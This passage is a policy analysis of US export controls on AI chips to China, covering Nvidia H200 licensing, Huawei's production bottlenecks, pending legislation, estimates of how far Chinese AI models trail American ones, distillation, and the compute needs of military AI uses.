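Supporters also say that Nvidia's sales in China take sales from Huawei, which needs the revenue and scale to improve. This holds when Huawei has unsold chips. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sale doesn't immediately reduce its revenue, although more competition could lower its prices or make it more cautious about building capacity. The argument should therefore get stronger as Chinese production grows. It was weak in 2025, when Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips.

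Sales to China pay for American research in a trivial sense, but this is a weak argument for allowing them. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development and still made a net profit of about $73 billion. It could have lost all of its roughly $17 billion in Chinese revenue without cutting research. The argument is somewhat stronger for smaller companies such as AMD, which have less to spare.

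### Does selling fill a gap?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest too. The case against selling rests on three assumptions: that China cannot make enough chips itself, that H200s would add a lot to its supply, and that the additional compute would matter for security. The first two are about quantities, and the third depends on what compute does for Chinese AI and the Chinese military.

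Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, in one package. It performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 12,500, roughly four fifths of the H200's. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs and has about 1.7 times the rated performance of an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Officials probably had this in mind when they called Huawei's systems comparable. But CloudMatrix uses about four times the electricity, which China has plenty of, and more than five times as many chips, when China is short of advanced chips.

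In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That would be a large increase, but well below the few million that US officials reportedly expected when they made their estimate in December. Both numbers are projections, and there is no reliable public count of the chips Huawei has actually made.

Manufacturing limits give reasons to doubt the higher estimate. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet tools, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's AI processors were usable. At that yield, SMIC could get roughly 30 good dies from each silicon wafer. Each 910C uses two dies, so making 600,000 of them would take about 40,000 wafers a year. Analysts think SMIC can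 process tens of thousands of advanced wafers a month, although many of those are used for phone chips. The supply of processor dies therefore constrains Huawei's output, but it is probably not the tightest constraint.

Memory looks like a tighter constraint on Huawei's output. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei bought many stacks from Samsung before BIS restricted them in December 2024, when China's own memory makers were only starting to produce them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese producer, might make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. The rest of Huawei's planned output would depend on old stock, smuggling or new Chinese suppliers. Huawei says it has developed its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950 series. The first of those chips has a TPP of only about 8,000, so the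 computing power Huawei produces in 2026 may grow less than the number of chips.

Some of Huawei's earlier output also depended on foreign manufacturing. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei AI product. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching design, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. CSIS mentions allegations that front companies obtained more than two million dies for Huawei. If they are true, the dies could have gone into as many as a million 910Cs. Huawei's 2025 sales are therefore a poor guide to what SMIC could produce without TSMC.

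An H200 gets around both bottlenecks because it comes with an advanced processor from TSMC and 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS would not normally let a Chinese company buy separately. In TPP, 200,000 H200s are equivalent to about 250,000 910Cs, which is about the number of 910Cs that CXMT's projected memory output could have supported in all of 2026.

Prices in China support the idea of a gap. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is over $100,000 per chip for a product that went on sale in 2024. Blackwell servers, which BIS has not licensed for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. If Huawei had produced millions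 of good substitutes, buyers would have little reason to pay so much. However, the price comes from one person familiar with the market, and demand for AI was also growing quickly, so it isn't enough to tell how many chips Huawei made.

Orders for a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 workstation card, support the same conclusion. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least three million of the cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or a little under $12,000 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

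Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of those orders. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a report of even larger orders, of which Nvidia could fill a smaller share. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so real demand is probably below three million cards. Still, the orders show that China's largest internet companies want much more computing power than Chinese suppliers can provide. They also support Huang's point that these companies would rather use Nvidia's software, even on a weaker chip.

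### Beijing's limits, and 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

China has not bought everything the United States is willing to sell, though both arguments tend to assume that it will. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

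Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export rules, as Morrison Foerster notes, so chips sent there should count towards the volume cap. If the figure is right, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s for use in the United States before BIS could license 600,000 for China. The 25 per cent tariff on 600,000 chips would come to about $4.7 billion at about $31,000 each, roughly the regional price in Megaspeed's records.

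The stockpile's combined TPP is about 9.5 billion, compared with 7.5 billion for the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei plans to make in a year. But the stockpile would be hard to use where it is. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them. The chips would draw about 420 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling and other equipment.

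Beijing's restrictions are selective. *The Information* reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to give priority to domestic suppliers for running finished models, which is easier to do on Chinese chips.

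The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips has a weakness, because Washington controls only the maximum number of chips that China gets, and Beijing can choose to take fewer. Beijing can import American chips for the work that Huawei's chips do badly and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Huawei then keeps much of the revenue and scale that the sales were supposed to take away.

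The limits also weaken the case against selling for now, because chips sitting unused in Hong Kong add nothing to Chinese AI. But Beijing could release them at any time, and 200,000 chips would be a substantial addition if they went to the companies training the best models. In a single cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Critics can also point out that Beijing would probably not admit any H200s if Chinese chips were equally good at training.

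A government that already had enough chips might set similar limits to protect its industry, so the limits alone do not show how severe the shortage is. The high prices buyers pay for chips make a shortage the more likely explanation. Beijing seems willing to make its companies wait for computing power now so that China has a stronger chip industry later.

### Would China have sought self-reliance anyway?

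China began trying to build its own chip industry before the US controls, although critics often say that the controls pushed it to do so. In June 2014 the Chinese government issued national guidelines for developing the industry, and a few months later it set up a state investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan. The "Made in China 2025" plan followed in 2015, with targets for replacing foreign technology. At the time, the United States was still selling China almost every commercial chip.

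Beijing has also replaced foreign products that its companies could buy freely. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on Chinese guidelines to phase Intel and AMD processors out of government computers, although ordinary versions of those processors needed no US licence. So allowing more sales would probably not have persuaded Beijing to give up its goal.

The controls may still have sped up China's chip effort and drawn private companies into it. Before them, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy an inferior Chinese AI chip, whatever the government wanted. Huang has said that Nvidia once had 95 per cent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips. American restrictions gave private companies a commercial reason to test Huawei's products and help fix them, help that the government could not easily have bought with subsidies. The Big Fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan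 in 2024, up from about 204 billion in the second round in 2019 and about two and a half times as much as the first. The controls could have contributed to that increase, but the fund had already grown between its first two rounds.

Washington temporarily cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so Chinese companies had reason to worry about American supply well before the chip rules of October 2022. Selling H200s in 2026 cannot remove that worry. Buyers have since seen the H20 allowed, blocked, allowed again and then discouraged by the Chinese government, and they will want a second supplier even if H200s are available this year.

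Restricting chip sales creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while restricting chipmaking equipment makes those substitutes harder to produce. Someone could therefore support selling some chips but want tighter limits on equipment, on the grounds that Huawei would lose both customers and production capacity. Amodei would restrict both chips and equipment, and Congress is moving in that direction.

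### Licences for companies with alleged military ties

Reuters reported in May 2026 that the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The US Defense Department had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Bloomberg reported that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to Congress in the autumn of 2025 that Alibaba belonged on the list too. Tencent and Alibaba deny working for the Chinese military.

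The approvals can legally coexist with the Defense Department's listings, even though the January 2026 rule excludes military users. The department's list mainly restricts its own purchases from the listed companies and does not ban exports to them. BIS uses a separate definition of a military end user, which depends on whether a company's activities are meant to support military uses. A company can meet the Defense Department's test through its links to the Chinese state or its part in military-civil fusion without meeting BIS's.

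These licences require officials to tell civilian uses from military ones at companies that another department has called military. BIS itself says this is difficult. Officials may have judged that the H200 is not powerful enough to matter, or that the customer checks will work. In November 2026 BIS put Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, on the Entity List over the risk of diversion, even though officials had approved Alibaba itself.

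### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

The January 2026 rule leaves nearly all decisions to the administration. BIS could raise the ceilings next month and start reviewing Blackwell chips case by case. The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Jim Banks leads in the Senate, would limit that discretion. It aims to block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If it became law on 20 December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028.

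The bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 uses a procedure modeled on the one for arms sales: the administration would notify Congress of a proposed export, and lawmakers would have 30 days to pass a joint resolution against it. This power is limited because the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The temporary ban on Blackwell chips would constrain the administration more. The H200 is much less powerful than Blackwell, so the ban would apparently still allow the sales that BIS already licenses.

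In 2025, Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill. The January 2026 rule includes a milder requirement that sales to China must not delay American orders.

The Megaspeed affair made members of both parties more willing to support a bill that had been in the works for months. Banks accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings, according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026). Prosecutors have also alleged that a Chinese chief executive worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology to China, The Business Times reports. The affair is a better argument for stronger enforcement than for a ban on licensed sales, since smuggling happens without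 licences, but lawmakers who distrust Nvidia are also less inclined to accept its case for selling.

The AI Overwatch Act is now part of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The House passed an earlier version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 8 December, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the negotiated text that week. The bill was not yet law on 9 December.

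The text also contains the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that China can now buy. He said the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which BIS has so far done only in part.

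The White House may dislike these measures as much as it disliked the GAIN AI Act, but Trump would have to veto the whole defence bill to block them. He vetoed a defence bill once before, in December 2020, over other provisions, and Congress overrode him.

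## Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

Nobody can directly measure how export controls have affected Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. Chinese models can be compared with American ones, but Chinese developers already trailed in large language models before October 2022. The controls have also never fully worked. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023 and have since smuggled or rented better chips, while their government has subsidised domestic ones. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute a model needs. A Chinese model close behind the best American one could therefore mean that chips matter less than Washington thought, or that the controls matter a lot despite their gaps.

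The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of estimates of who has the compute, statements by Chinese developers, and tests of how far their models trail.

### Who has the compute

The best-known estimate of how AI computing power is divided between countries dates from April 2025 and is already old. In that study, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues put about 75 per cent of the performance of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China. They estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. They also counted by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that serves only ByteDance would count as Malaysian.

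Newer figures for single sites suggest a wide gap. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts this at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. It also estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly four times the rated performance of all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in the whole year.

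Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Both are small, and ByteDance or Alibaba can spend far more, so tenfold is a round figure for the gap facing a developer with little compute, not a measured ratio between the US and China.

Only part of this gap comes from the controls. American developers also have more money. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls, but their orders for millions of Nvidia workstation cards show that they have money they can't spend on the chips they want. CFR, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, argues that three million H200s would give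 China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Some of the present shortage is Beijing's own choice, however, because it has left hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s in Hong Kong.

The shortage is likely to last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

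### What Chinese developers say

In a May 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named compute as the one thing keeping China's top AI developers from catching their American rivals, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). The transcript leaked in July.

The transcript is probably authentic, but this isn't certain. Momentum Works (2026), which published parts of it, described a PDF "claiming to be the transcript". Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, called the comments "widely attributed" to Liang and reported that DeepSeek suspended its second fundraising round days after they spread. Because Liang was raising money, he had a reason to tell investors that he mainly lacked something money could buy. But he was speaking privately, so he probably wasn't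 trying to influence American policy.

Liang also reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked this ratio against the chips' specifications and found it reasonable for running finished models. For training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 delivers eight to ten times the performance of one of Huawei's current chips, which would make DeepSeek's allocation equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

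Other developers have made similar public statements. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to using less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap with American AI may be "actually widening".

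These people may be complaining because they want Beijing to admit more Nvidia chips, or because they want an excuse for being behind. How they use their chips is better evidence. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs, even though Huawei's chips are available and the government wants companies to use them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

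So the chip shortage is real and affects Chinese developers. How much it has held them back is harder to judge, because a company short of chips may still produce an excellent model.

### How many months behind?

Evaluators usually measure how far Chinese AI trails American AI in months, by finding the American model that a Chinese model roughly matches and counting the time since that American model's release. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

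The US government's estimate is close to this. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. It treated the models like students sitting an exam and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

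chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this formula to all the results put Chinese and American models on a single scale of ability. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of about two months. Both numbers could come from honest testing, because the gap depends heavily on the task. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test in which models translate software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, but find it much harder to prepare for private ones. CAISI's parent department enforces the export controls and might like to see a large gap, but CAISI committed to its set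 of tests before seeing the results, which makes its finding hard to dismiss on those grounds.

For the same reason, percentages are a poor measure of the gap. Caixin Global reports that Stanford's index puts it at 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. If both countries' models score above 90 on an easy test, their scores will differ by only a few points, however many months separate them.

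Moonshot's Kimi K3 made this question harder to answer in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, in a front-end coding test by the evaluation company Arena. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, and Fable 5 on 12. On those benchmarks, K3 was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol and somewhat behind Fable 5.

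At hacking, however, Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The most capable American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten tries.

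K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at these tasks. Before K3's release, the British institute had found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on narrow cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter that summarised the study.

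Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was announced in October and is a version of K3 with more training after the main run. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone has been able to download it since early November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It also scored above DeepSeek's latest model, a version of V4.1-Flash. Less than a month later, two newer American models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch AI's own index. A Chinese release can close most of the gap for a few weeks, so estimates of China's lag tend to be smaller just after a release than just before one. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026)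 put the possible lag at up to nine months.

These comparisons cover only models the public can test, but American developers also have stronger ones that they haven't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, identifies three unreleased models in charts that Anthropic published in December. The newest, from November, scores well above Fable 5.2. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but nobody has published comparable data.

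Released Chinese models seem to trail American ones by six to nine months in general, though the gap in individual skills can be well outside that range. The general gap shows little sign of having grown between 2023 and mid-2026, even though the controls got tighter and American chips improved several times over. That is evidence against the strongest claims for the controls. It is also roughly what one would expect if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed about the same, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation.

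### What a tenfold shortage costs in time

A simple model shows how a shortage of chips could turn into a delay. Suppose an American developer produces a model today with an amount of compute C, and a Chinese rival has only C ÷ r. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for the same result by g each year, the cost after t years is C ÷ g^t. The rival can match the model once that equals C ÷ r, which means g^t = r, and so

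delay in years = ln r ÷ ln g

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that g is about 6. At that value, a tenfold shortage would cause a delay of 2.30 ÷ 1.79, or about 1.3 years. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. The table gives the delay in months for three sizes of shortage.

| Shortage (r) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
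|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 10-fold | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| 30-fold | 37 | 23 | 10 |

The delay grows slowly as the shortage gets worse. With g at 6, each further tripling of the shortage adds only about seven months, so even a very strict control causes a limited delay. A seven-month lag could result from a threefold shortage with g at 6 or a tenfold shortage with g at 60. We therefore can't infer how short of compute Chinese developers are from the lag unless we know how fast algorithms are improving.

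The formula holds the Chinese developer's compute fixed, but that compute also grows. If it multiplies by h each year, the delay becomes ln r ÷ (ln g + ln h). Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and if a Chinese developer kept up that pace, a tenfold shortage would cause a delay of about 10 months instead of 15. The formula also assumes that both sides get each new algorithm at the same time, which makes the delay look too short. American companies no longer publish many of their methods, and a rival that needs four months to work one out is four months further behind. The rival also needs time to carry out a new training run.

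The controls are responsible for only part of the compute gap r, and so for only part of the lag, though nobody knows how much. If Chinese developers would have had a third of their rivals' compute anyway because they had less money, and the controls reduced that to a tenth, then the controls account for a factor of about 3.3. With g at 6, that factor explains eight months of the 15-month lag.

With a tenfold shortage and a g of six, the basic formula predicts a delay about twice as long as evaluators observe. The richest Chinese companies may have a smaller shortage than that. Their own growth in compute explains some of the difference, and copying from American models may explain more. A delay of several months from the controls seems plausible, but a delay of several years is hard to reconcile with the tests.

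### One training run is a small target

China can probably assemble enough chips for one very large training run despite the controls, which may limit how much they hold back Chinese AI. A run of 10^26 operations, a common shorthand for frontier training, needs only about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is well below the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024. On paper, the Horinger site could complete the run in about 36 days, or 48 if its Huawei chips achieved only 30 per cent of their peak.

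Strong models may not need even that much. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

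Kimi K3 probably took even less computing power to train. A standard rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in training as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens in its training data. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens and estimates about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. About 7,800 H100s could do that in 90 days.

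Chinese chips can handle runs of nearly this size. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham finds the claim technically feasible. He estimates that the run used 10^25 operations and took about 33 days. But LongCat performs well below the best models, and 50,000 GB300s could in theory complete the larger K3 run in about five days.

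Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but he does not conclude that chip controls no longer matter. He wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use chips.

A method that works on a small model often fails on a large one, so developers have to test at several sizes. They also try different mixtures of data and train versions they never release. Epoch AI finds that most of the compute AI companies use goes to experiments, and Cunningham suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the total for a new model. If the share is a fifth, a model with a final run of 10^26 operations needs 5 × 10^26 in total, or about 40,000 H100s running all year. A developer with a tenth of that compute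 can still complete the final run by setting aside enough for it, but it has to choose its methods after far fewer tests.

A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s. At the $1.60 an hour implied by Tencent's abandoned lease with Oracle, that would cost about $112 million. By comparison, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

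Serving users takes much of the rest. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. Serving a popular model can use up the chips its developer wanted for research. Reinforcement learning also needs the same chips, since it spends most of its time generating possible answers.

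This suggests that the controls hamper everything a Chinese developer does more than they block any particular model. It also means a threshold based on a single training run, or on a cluster large enough for one, misses much of what Chinese companies are short of.

### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by sending another developer's stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method the industry loosely calls distillation. The stronger model's developer has already done the experiments and training that made those answers good.

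Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, doesn't take much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent.

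Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same accusation against Moonshot, The Decoder reports. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones.

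Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed US official told the agency that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two Republican committee chairmen found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

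The Decoder suggests that K3's weak hacking results support the accusations. They might, because anyone copying from the public versions of American models would collect few good examples of hacking. Those versions refuse much of this work, whereas the institutes tested the models with their safeguards switched off. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking than into coding, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

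Epoch AI concludes from a review of the evidence that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several times over, but not tenfold. If it cuts the compute needed to a third, a tenfold shortage becomes 3.3-fold, and with g at 6 the delay falls from 15 months to eight. This matches CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the match is weak evidence because so many of the inputs are uncertain.

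Distillation can also produce smaller models that need less computing power to run, which helps with the shortage of chips for serving users. It is less useful for reinforcement learning, where a model has to practise on its own, and it can't put a developer ahead of the model it copies. A Chinese company can also only query models that American developers make available. If Anthropic kept a model like its November one in-house for an extra six months, a rival that relied on copying would have to wait six months longer to start copying it, however many chips it had.

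## Would fewer chips make China's military weaker?

A chip shortage that delays DeepSeek or Moonshot by several months matters for American defence only if it also affects the Chinese armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA might be unable to get enough chips for its own work, or it might have to wait longer for better models from Chinese companies. How much either would hurt depends on how the PLA wants to use AI, because some military uses need one small chip and others need a model trained on tens of thousands of chips.

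### Military uses by the compute they need

| Military use | Rough compute needed | Would a national shortage bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition software on drones and missiles | One small chip per weapon, and a few GPUs for training | No |
| Planning and intelligence analysis | Four GPUs for one copy of a large model, hundreds for heavy use | Rarely |
| Weapons simulation | Dozens of GPUs, or a supercomputer for the largest jobs | Only for the largest jobs |
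| Cyber operations with the strongest models | Tens of thousands of GPUs to train the model, and many more to use it widely | Yes, mainly by delaying the model |

Recognition software can run on chips far below the thresholds for AI chips, and training it takes little compute. Eight H100s could perform 10^21 operations, a generous estimate for training such software, in under four days. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues for stricter controls but accepts that computer vision often doesn't need advanced chips.

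Planning and intelligence work increasingly uses large language models. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted systems to predict political unrest, match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths.

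Researchers at Xi'an Technological University say their DeepSeek-based system can assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a planning team, according to Brandsit's *The paradox of the Chinese military*. Speed alone doesn't show that the assessments are good.

The largest weapons simulations need supercomputers, which BIS controls separately, but smaller ones run on ordinary AI chips. In April 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, paid about $53,000 to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations under a computing contract that required at least 24 A100s (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). A national chip shortage is unlikely to stop a job of that size. Designing new nuclear warheads without testing them takes far more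 computing, but China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and in 2016 it built the world's fastest supercomputer with Chinese processors.

The strength of the model matters more for cyber operations than for drones, which only need recognition software that is good enough. An attacker looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software is competing with defenders who may have a better model.

### A trillion parameters on four chips

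The chips that run a model need enough memory to hold its parameters. Developers often compress these to 4 bits each, or half a byte, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so four have 564 GB. That is enough to hold the model and leave 64 GB for the text it is working on.

In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, about $61,500 each. Four would cost just under $250,000 at that price. If the model is open-weight, a PLA unit can download it and run it on a closed network, where the developer can't see or stop what the unit does. Export controls can't realistically prevent this, because officials would have to keep four chips away from one buyer in a country that has hundreds of thousands of them.

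Larger models can also run on a few rented servers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. Two standard servers with eight H200s each have 2,256 GB of memory. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to such servers, for about $62,000 each. If each contract covered one server, the school rented enough memory for a model the size of K3.

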